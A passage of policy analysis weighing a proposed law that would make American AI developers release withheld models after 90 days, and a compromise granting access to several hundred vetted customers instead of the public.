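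Such a package would burden a company far less than giving up its exclusive model, but it would bind every leading American developer only if it were law. A law would also remove the need for an agreement among the companies, which might violate antitrust law. Without a law, a company that waits 90 days loses research time to any competitor that doesn't.

As a compromise, the law could let a company use a withheld model for research after 90 days if it gives access to several hundred vetted customers instead of the general public. Distillers would find it harder to get access, and people outside the company would still use the model and report its faults. But vetted customers are a narrow group, so the company would learn less than from a public release. The compromise would also achieve less of what Patel most wants from a release, because voters and most officials still couldn't try the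 model themselves.
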